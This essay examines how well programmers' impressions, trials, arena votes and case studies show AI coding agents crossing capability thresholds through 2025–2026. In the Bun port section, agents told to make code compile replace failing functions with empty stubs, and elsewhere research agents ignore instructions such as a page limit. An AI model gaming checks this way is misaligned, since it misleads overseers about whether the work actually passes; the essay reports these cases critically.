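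Copying doesn't explain everything, though, because people who had simply repeated a story would probably agree on the month and the model. Woolf says he kept trying to break the models with projects that would have taken him months, and they kept doing them correctly. There is also a little evidence from behaviour. Willison noted that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, had made 1,658 code contributions in a year, with only occasional ones until November and a marked rise from December to February. However, that is one person's record, and Lütke may have begun coding more because of other people's enthusiasm.

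The reports are good evidence that many experienced programmers handed much more of their work to agents around the end of 2025, which means that the models passed many usefulness thresholds within a couple of months. The reports are much weaker evidence of a step change, and some don't claim one. Willison calls Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 incremental improvements in his September talk, and he says in his May post that agents went from "often-work to mostly-work".

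Woolf claimed a step change, writing that Opus 4.5 and the models after it were "an order of magnitude better" than coding models only months older. By then he was using Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, so his judgement covers more than one round of releases. The phrase is also hard to interpret without a unit. If it means that agents can finish projects about ten times larger, a much smaller gain in accuracy per step could explain it.

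### Programmers who saw less

Some users doubted that there had been an inflection point. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a commenter on *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* wondered how much of it was marketing. He had been trying to build a game in Codex with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both newer than the November models, and said they "really do struggle". Another commenter in the thread saw a big inflection point, but for security specialists and in the spring of 2026.

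Osmani suspected that Karpathy's experience applied more to new or personal projects than to old codebases, which matches Lambert's caveat. Many of the enthusiastic reports describe such projects, including Ford's abandoned side projects and Woolf's library. A programmer who maintains a large commercial system could fairly say that little had changed.

Users also disagree about how much skill the new agents require. In Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, a programmer who stopped coding in early 2023 describes returning after Opus 4.5 came out. He found he could be productive without looking at the code, and in a weekend he connected most of his messaging and email accounts to a personal tool. He had the impression that this hadn't been possible before Opus 4.5, but his long break left him poorly placed to compare. He still drew on his software design experience to guide the agents.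 Willison said on a podcast that engineering skill was the reason he could work so fast with agents, and that he had trouble imagining a non-specialist producing software fit for other people to use.

A stricter definition would exclude many of these reports. Replying to Willison in November, O'Shei (2026) argued in *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture* that a real inflection point changes how engineers design a system or what it costs to run, for example by letting them remove software they had added to guard against a model's mistakes. He proposed asking "which failures quietly stopped happening". O'Shei doesn't apply this test to particular models, but Karpathy's January post partly answers the question for late 2025. Simple syntax errors had largely given way to subtle conceptual ones, which are harder to spot in review. By O'Shei's standard, this is progress, but it wouldn't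 justify removing the checks.

### Willison's three inflection points

In his anniversary review, Willison counts three inflection points in twelve months and considers a fourth. He gives a criterion for each but never states a success rate.

| When | Main models he names | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 and the GPT-5.1 family | The default result is generally right, and the agent is clearly faster than working alone |
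| June and July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Given a goal and the necessary tools, the model can solve the problem by brute force |
| September and October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 | The model can build credible 3D models of almost anything, and games that are fun |
| November 2026 (undecided) | Claude Fable 5.2 | If a user can imagine and clearly describe a piece of software, the model can build it |

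The first criterion is close to a usefulness threshold. The second would lower that threshold, because a user who supplies only a goal spends less time on instructions.

### Goals and tools

This time Willison was impressed from the start. After five and a half hours with Fable 5 on its release day, he called it "something of a beast" in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). The model added a feature to one of his programs that lets an agent pause and ask for approval, then rewrote parts of a second program to support that feature properly. He did what felt like several days' work in several hours. The tokens he used that day would have cost about $110 at full price.

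Willison's best example came two days later, in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026). He gave Fable 5 a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar and one line of instructions, then left it to work. Fable started a local copy of the application and built test pages to recreate the bug. It had no obvious way to see or control his browser, so it wrote code that found the right window and took screenshots of it. It edited the application to simulate a key press that would open the faulty dialog box, then wrote a small web server to collect measurements from the page.

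The case shows unusual persistence, but not that only Fable could have solved the problem. Partway through, Fable triggered a safeguard and the session switched to the older Opus 4.8, which found and tested the fix using methods Fable had worked out. Willison doesn't report trying Opus 4.8 from the start. The fix was two lines long, and the session would have cost about $12 at full price. That could be worthwhile for someone who spent the time on other things, but a programmer who knew where to look would have been quicker and cheaper.

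Other users thought Fable 5 was a large improvement. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cherny calling the model the biggest step up he had felt since Opus 4.5. Cherny was impressed that it took measurements and confirmed that a bug was gone before declaring success, and Willison saw much the same. Cherny works for Anthropic, so Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, is a more independent source. According to The Shortcut's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, Mollick found the model beat almost every other public model he had used by a considerable margin.

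Willison has since applied the label "Fable class" to several other models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November he gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. This illustrates his criterion well, because he supplied only a goal and some tools. It is weaker evidence about June, because both models came out months later.

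### 3D modelling and games

Willison dates the third inflection point to September and October, but other users made similar claims in the summer. Financial Express' *What coders built with Claude Fable 5 in 24 hours* (2026) reported that people had built whole Minecraft clones from single prompts in June. By 2 August, Kobsik's *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI from rough color blocks* (2026) described a shooter, a submarine game and a kart racer, each made from one prompt to Opus 5.

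Some of these users compared models more directly than the programmers of late 2025 did. One gave the same request for a Roman siege engine to Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. All three produced something recognisable, but the Opus 5 version had more working parts and a more detailed setting. Another user compared a scene by Opus 5 with one that Claude Opus 4 had made from a similar request a year earlier. The older scene consisted of flat blocks of colour. Kobsik warns that these comparisons are not a benchmark, because nobody standardised the tasks or controlled how many attempts each model got.

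Independent users confirm the improvement in 3D work but not Willison's date for it. Willison says he first noticed the improvement with Fable 5. The evidence fits a series of gains from June to October better than a single jump in the autumn.

His more unusual claim is that Opus 5.5 was the first model he'd used that appeared to understand fun. On 5 August he had Fable 5 build a game about a raccoon heist from an old tweet, and wrote that day that it did "a pretty good job", but by November he remembered the game as one that "played really poorly". GPT-5.6 Sol did better, but its game became dull after 90 seconds. In September he was still telling audiences that only people seemed able to design a fun game. Then he told Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game "a LOT more fun". It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, which he said went from boring to deeply entertaining.

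The comparison isn't like-for-like, because Opus 5.5 was revising a different game and had 12 hours and an explicit instruction to make it more fun. Willison doesn't say whether he gave Fable 5 the same chance. In Future of Being Human's *I asked Anthropic's Fable 5 to create a video game*, an academic similarly took a game about a soap bubble through more than 20 versions with Fable 5 in July, and he still smiled every time he played it. Repeated revision may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Both men were judging games based on their own ideas, which probably made them generous. However, Willison adds that people at two conferences since September had shown him games of their own that felt worthwhile.

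Counting prompts doesn't make these demonstrations comparable either, because a model that has hours to test and revise its work has a large advantage over one that answers in minutes. One user's Minecraft clone used 25 million tokens. Root.cz's *Claude napsal 3D střílečku v 1,4 MB HTML souboru* reports that an Anthropic employee's one-prompt shooter took Fable 5.2 about eight hours and cost roughly $550.

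### Is Fable 5.2 another inflection point?

Two weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Willison hadn't decided whether it was a step change. He said the model's taste almost exactly matched his own and that he was getting an unusual amount done. As evidence, he listed eight releases of his two main software projects in three weeks, including fixes for problems he had put off for years. But the first release is dated 8 November, the day before Fable 5.2 came out, so unless he had early access, he began at least some of this work with an older model.

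In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz says he thinks most people won't find Fable 5.2 appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. He still uses Opus by default, but considers Fable 5.2 clearly worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. The benchmark results he lists are also uneven. Fable 5.2 scored 67.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5, but led 74.6% to 58.7% on a version with scientific tasks. On ProgramBench, another coding benchmark, it trailed 85.6% to 91.2%. On this evidence, whether Fable 5.2 crosses a threshold would depend on how hard a user's work is, and Willison was using it on problems he had for years lacked the patience to solve.

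Other reactions were mixed too. Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), or "jagged AGI". In TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'*, a Shopify engineer said it could almost always finish a job with little intervention. But Andon Labs, which runs a simulated vending-machine business as a benchmark, found that Fable 5.2 negotiated badly and suspected suppliers and customers of being part of a test. When Willison asked for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at the model's highest setting, it ran out of tokens.

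Willison's proposed criterion would be difficult to apply even with more evidence, because if Fable 5.2 fails to build something, a sympathetic user can always say the description wasn't clear enough. A fairer test would fix the description in advance and give it to both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Willison asked AI companies to publish this sort of comparison.

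## How accurately do users judge whether a model has improved?

Most of the programmers who reported a change in late 2025 compared the new models with their memories of older ones. They could have been wrong about how much time a model saved them, how good its output was, or whether it was better than its predecessor. Researchers have tested how accurately people make all three judgements. Anthropic also twice investigated complaints about Claude and published its findings, which provide another check on users' judgements.

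### METR's 2025 trial of time saved

METR tested the first judgement in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks on open-source projects, some with AI and some without. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

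Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, which was two hours on average.

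| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |

The confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. But even 2% longer is far from what the developers believed.

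The developers misjudged how much difference AI made, even though they had supplied the times themselves. They were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. AI's effect is harder to judge because nobody sees how long a job done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. Each developer did only about 15 jobs, of very different lengths, so a 19% difference would be easy to miss.

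The work may also have felt faster because it was easier. When AI was available, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the results and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said using AI took less effort.

We can't infer much from the slowdown about later agents or other kinds of work. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, and the tools' unreliability all contributed to it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Even the early-2025 tools could have helped with small new projects, like many of those in the enthusiastic reports of late 2025.

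The trial gives more reason to distrust modest claims about time saved than large ones. The developers believed they had gained 20% when they had actually lost time, an error of 39 percentage points. An error of that size wouldn't overturn a report that a week's work now takes a day, although people who claim very large gains may also make larger errors.

### Why the follow-up couldn't settle the matter

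METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They completed more than 800 tasks, and METR again chose at random whether AI was allowed on each one. In the results, published in February (METR, 2026), returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so either group may have had no speed-up.

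METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, and another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

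METR argues that the missing developers and jobs were probably those with the most to gain from AI, so the true speed-up is likely larger than it estimated. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell where AI helps them most, and in the first trial they badly misjudged how much it helped. Their reluctance to give up AI shows that they value it, either for its speed or because it makes the work more pleasant. The experiment also began three months before Claude Opus 4.5 came out, so it isn't a clean test of the models that programmers praised that winter.

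METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, publishing the results in May (METR, 2026). The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the *value* of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The gap exists partly because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much.

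Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

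Respondents to METR's survey remembered a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and reported a twofold gain for March 2026. If they overstated both gains by a similar amount, the rise could still be real. But the 2025 figure relies on their memories from a year earlier, and METR hasn't yet surveyed the same people twice.

### Quality of the output

People can also misjudge the quality of a model's answers. For *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made the language models better judges, but it didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings, probably because they didn't know which facts were wrong.

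Programmers have an advantage in judging a model because they can run the code it writes. But a program that works today may be hard to maintain, and the extra work may fall on someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 developers in which review times and bugs grew several times faster than individual output. A developer who sees only her own output could honestly report a gain while her colleagues spend longer checking her code.

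Differences in quality also make time measurements harder to interpret. In METR's second experiment, some developers said their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. If AI led them to work more thoroughly, the time measurements would understate its benefit.

### Informal comparisons between models

Many users compare models by trying them on their own work, a practice known as *vibe testing*. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical volunteers and found that 82% had done this and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

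To see how personal needs affect such comparisons, the researchers invented four users with different levels of coding experience. A language model rewrote benchmark problems to suit each user, and language models then compared two answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won automatically. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on one of the benchmarks.

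| Invented user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions unless prompted otherwise, while the smaller model explained its code like a tutor. A beginner who pasted in the original problem would therefore prefer the smaller model, but one who asked for an explanation would probably prefer GPT-5.1. Two users can disagree about which model is better without either being wrong. A user who tries a new model with old prompts may be reacting mainly to its default style.

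The size of these reversals is uncertain because the judges were language models. They agreed with human judges 89% of the time on the original problems, but Itzhak and colleagues had people check only eight comparisons on the rewritten problems, and the results were inconclusive.

### Blind voting

Blind voting removes one obvious bias, which is knowing which company made the model. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then estimates a strength β for each model from many such votes. To allow for style, researchers can add terms for the differences between the two answers:

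P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Here σ is a function that turns any score into a probability, Δ₁ might be the difference in length, and γ₁ is how strongly that difference predicts the vote. Without the style terms, a model that usually writes longer answers gets credit for length as part of its strength.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang used this method to investigate why Claude ranked lower than users' everyday experience suggested it should. Length had a larger effect than headings, lists or bold text. After they adjusted for all four, GPT-4o-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. In this case, users' informal impressions may have been a better guide than the unadjusted votes.

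A later French study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a government-run site, and found that several aspects of style matter. When many features were considered together, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference) in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in the variety of vocabulary with 17% higher odds. Between two evenly matched answers, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54% respectively. These effects are small for any one vote, but many models are so closely matched that adjusting for style moved 36 of them by at least ten places in the ranking, including one OpenAI model that fell 48.

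The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily right. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, and adjusting for length then removes a real difference in quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side.

Clearer instructions might make voters less likely to favor longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, judges followed detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, and the longer answer won only 51% of the time. However, the answers were short, so there were fewer differences in length to influence the judges.

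Averages can also hide disagreement between voters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with one standard rating method and only 0.04 with another. The paper concludes that people's preferences differ greatly, but some users had cast only 25 votes across as many as 20 models. With so few votes, individual rankings would differ even if everyone had the same preferences. The large gap between the two correlations, which were calculated from the same votes, also suggests that much of the disagreement is noise.

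### Complaints about Claude

Complaints test whether users can notice an unannounced change. In August 2025, and again from March 2026, many people complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describe what the company eventually found.

| What went wrong | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Worse answers to 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, and up to 16% in the worst hour |
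| A server setting was wrong | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, and obvious errors in code |
| A bug affected how Claude chose its next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Sometimes ruled out the likeliest word |
| Claude Code used less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
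| New instructions told Claude Code to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Users were right both times that something had changed, and they noticed before Anthropic's tests detected it. In 2025, the company's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In 2026, an unrelated change to the display hid the deletion bug from most of the staff testing the product.

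Anthropic took weeks to confirm users' complaints in both 2025 and 2026. Complaints began in early August 2025, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month because the first reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, confirmed two faults on 9 September, and the full explanation followed on 17 September. In 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and published its findings on 23 April.

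Users were less reliable about the cause. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening its models or cutting quality at busy times. Anthropic denied both, and in 2026 it also ruled out a fault in the models themselves. Willison (2026) pointed out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that all three problems that spring were in the harness. No outsider has checked Anthropic's denials. The suspicion of a deliberate cut was not entirely wrong, either. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort because some users were waiting too long for answers, even though its own tests had shown slightly worse results. It announced the change inside Claude Code and later called it "the wrong tradeoff".

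Individual users also overgeneralised. On 9 September 2025, a developer wrote in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* that "anyone actually using" Claude Code had felt the drop in quality. But according to Anthropic, the bug that sent messages to the wrong server never affected about 70% of Claude Code users, although some of them may have encountered one of the other bugs.

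The timing of complaints can also be misleading. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints in Fortune on 14 April, after Anthropic had fixed the first two problems of that spring and two days before the third began. The people complaining had probably experienced real faults, but anyone who looked for a cause around the date of the backlash would have searched in the wrong week.

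The two investigations don't show how often users complain when nothing is wrong. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's 100,000 users complain in an ordinary week, and that a new fault leads another 400 to complain. The company has good reason to investigate the rise, even though most of that week's complaints have nothing to do with the fault. Users as a group can therefore be good at detecting faults even when any one complaint is weak evidence.

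These faults could also make the next model look better than it is. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, after Anthropic had restored the higher reasoning setting and fixed the deletion bug. Someone who compared it with the Opus 4.6 they had used in March would have credited the new model with the improvement from both repairs.

### What makes a user's report more informative

Users can avoid some errors in judging a new model by choosing the tasks before they try it, since it is easy to pick tasks that suit the model afterwards. Tasks that the old model failed are useful, but the old model should attempt them again too. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so some of those failures were bad luck, and a new model that is no better would still solve a few.

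Someone else, or a script, can then randomly assign each job to one of the models and hide the model's name. Both models should use the same harness and settings. Blind voters still respond to style, so it also helps to decide in advance what counts as success, such as passing a set of tests.

While working, the user should log the time spent and every correction. Willison's two accounts of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one written at the time and one a year later, differ on this point, and a count of corrections would have settled it. The log should also include the date, the harness version and the reasoning setting, because Claude Code's default changed in March 2026 while the model's name stayed the same. Such details also help developers. Anthropic said that the specific, reproducible examples users posted had allowed it to find the faults.

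Finally, a report needs to include the failures. Five impressive successes are weak evidence if the user made 30 attempts. But if the model succeeds on all five of five tasks chosen in advance, that is good evidence that it succeeds more than half the time, because a model with a 50% success rate would have only a 3% chance of doing so. The programmer in the first section, whose break-even point was 50%, could therefore learn in a few days whether a model was worth using.

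She would find it much harder to show that one model was better than another. Models C and D in that example succeeded 47% and 53% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, she would need to give each model about 1,100 jobs.

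## What can a case study show about a new capability?

Some tasks are too large to run more than once. When one attempt costs thousands of dollars, researchers usually watch it closely and describe what happened. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that such tests give early warning, because what an agent can do now with a large budget and some help may soon be widespread.

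One verified success proves that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, including the harness, the budget and any human help. It leaves the success rate almost unknown. Even if the experimenter made only one attempt and would have published a failure too, a success rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. If she made ten attempts and published the best, a model with a 10% success rate would have had a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

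To locate a threshold, a case study also has to give the same task to earlier models, and even then one attempt per model is weak evidence. If two models each succeed half the time, then in a quarter of such comparisons the older one will fail and the newer one will succeed. Kapoor and colleagues warn that differences between runs can exceed differences between agents, so they don't think these tests can cleanly rank models.

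### The C compiler

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, Willison had trouble finding tasks that it could do and Opus 4.5 couldn't. He thought the most convincing story about the new model came from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes setting 16 copies of Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. (A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run.)

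The harness was simple. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project, claimed a task by writing a small text file, and merged its changes with the other agents' changes when it finished. A loop then started a new session. The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access and produced 100,000 lines of Rust code.

The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites that Carlini used. It could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It also compiled several other large programs and the video game Doom.

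Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude 4 models, which makes this case much more useful than most for locating a threshold.

| Model | What Carlini says it managed |
|---|---|
| Opus models before 4.5 | Barely able to produce a working compiler |
| Opus 4.5 | A working compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project |
| Opus 4.6 | A compiler that could build Linux and many other large projects, but not all |

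This case has two thresholds, and which model crossed "the" threshold depends on what someone needs a compiler for. Small errors also compound when building Linux, since a mistake in one file can stop the whole kernel from working.

Carlini reports the earlier results in two sentences, without saying how many attempts each model made or whether the older ones had 16 agents, $20,000 and the same tests. These details matter because Opus 4.6 also got stuck on Linux at first. All 16 agents kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's work. Carlini solved this by writing a test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with Claude's. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in that selection, and the agents could work on different bugs at the same time. An Opus 4.5 team without this program might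 have failed for the same reason, whatever its ability.

### How much did Carlini do?

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) has a fair title, because Carlini left the coding to the agents but says he put most of his effort into designing their environment. He found good test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for recurring mistakes and added tests to catch them. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up automatic checks that prevented this. He also kept the test output short, and added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests because Claude would otherwise spend hours running them instead of making progress.

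This work limits which other tasks we should expect Opus 4.6 to manage, though the result is still real. Carlini writes that the tests must be nearly perfect or Claude will solve the wrong problem. Compilers are unusual because they have large public test suites, and a new compiler's output can be checked against that of a trusted existing one.

The finished compiler also had serious weaknesses. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a program, were still buggy. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but wasn't fully successful.

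Because Anthropic published the code, outsiders could judge it. Willison (2026) summarised a generally positive review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang. Users were harsher. Kapoor and colleagues cite the first problem reported on the project's public page, titled "Hello world does not compile", a reference to the simplest program that beginners write. They think the compiler looked impressive to people who compared it with what agents could do before, and underwhelming to people who compared it with production software. The first comparison is the relevant one for a claim about capability thresholds, while the second matters to anyone deciding whether to use the compiler.

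### The Bun port

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was testing his employer's model.

The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 workflows in Claude Code over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In each workflow, one copy wrote or fixed some code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at full price, roughly eight times as much as the compiler.

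Claude had more to work from than Carlini's agents did. The old code specified what almost every line of the new code should do, and Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that worked for either language. Sumner also knew the program in detail. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, had it write the conclusions into a guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

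He supervised the work throughout, reading the output and changing the workflows when something went wrong. Within two minutes of the first full run, the agents were undoing one another's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked them to get the code to compile, and they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. He added a rule for the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

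All the tests passed on six platforms before Sumner merged the new code, and none had been skipped or deleted. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, or failures in things that used to work. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from finished versions of a program, so the feature worked in testing but failed for some users. The team has fixed all 19 regressions.

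The Bun case provides stronger evidence about quality after delivery. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says it starts 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise barely anyone noticed the change. Willison confirmed the switch in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. An engineer at Prisma, a database company, said the new version fixed memory leaks and a connection problem that had affected its service.

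The port is much weaker evidence of a threshold. Sumner says he didn't expect it to work, but he doesn't report trying an older model, even on the three trial files. He also says he would have had to write his own harness without Claude Code's workflow feature. The software, the tests and the supervisor could therefore have contributed as much to the success as Fable 5 did.

His estimate of the time saved should also be treated with caution. He thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, but he also says the team would never have done it by hand. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time.

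### Woolf's harder and harder projects

Max Woolf, the sceptical programmer whose Rust version of scikit-learn was mentioned earlier, took a different approach. In *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, Woolf (2026) recalls that when Opus 4.5 came out, his colleagues wanted to know whether it was a significant improvement on Sonnet 4.5. He then tried a series of increasingly ambitious projects, from simple programs for collecting information about YouTube videos to scikit-learn (Willison, 2026).

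Making each task harder than the last is a good way to find out where a model stops being useful. We learn more from one success on an easy job and one on a very hard job than from two on easy jobs, and Woolf's doubts make it less likely that he was lenient. But he moved to newer models while he was learning to use agents. If a project would have failed in November and succeeded in February, either the newer model or his greater skill could explain the difference. Willison's game projects have the same problem because he gave different games to different models.

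Woolf could have answered his colleagues' question by giving Sonnet 4.5 the same projects in the same order and noting where each model first failed. That would also have shown how far apart in the sequence those first failures were, which a single task can't show.

### An unpublished machine-learning task

Carlini, Sumner and Woolf all chose their own tasks and judged most of the results themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model before release, describes a test by outsiders. They gave an early version of the model a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution, so the model couldn't have memorised it. The solution depended on five insights.

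Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the ideas, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, build and test those four ideas. That estimate came from people working on a simplified version of the task, because nobody had timed a person on the full version.

This is better evidence of a difference between models than the Bun port is, because both models attempted the same task. But five insights is a small sample. If six discoveries fell at random among ten chances, five for each model, Mythos Preview would get at least four of them about 26% of the time. The card also omits the number of attempts each model made.

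The testers' reading of the model's work adds something that the count leaves out. They saw it test hypotheses, fix failures and reason competently about a complex problem, and they called it a significant step up in usefulness for research. They also found that it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. It ran short of time and never completed the full task. And they cautioned that the task was unusually easy to automate because it was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback. (Anthropic's own staff made bolder claims about the model's research in its first weeks, which shrank when the company followed them up.)

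### When the original researchers are the judges

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without quick feedback. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. An agent got six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if they were reviewing for the conference.

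The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers, with almost no help on the engineering. The original authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, though they found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

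The logs show that the agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using small or artificial datasets, and then argued that no approach of that kind could work. One of the reviewers, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent and ignored instructions, including the conference's nine-page limit.

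The two agents sent their drafts to other AI models for review, and those reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to one automated reviewer that was far more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts. A developer who used only that reviewer could have reported that AI agents now write publishable research.

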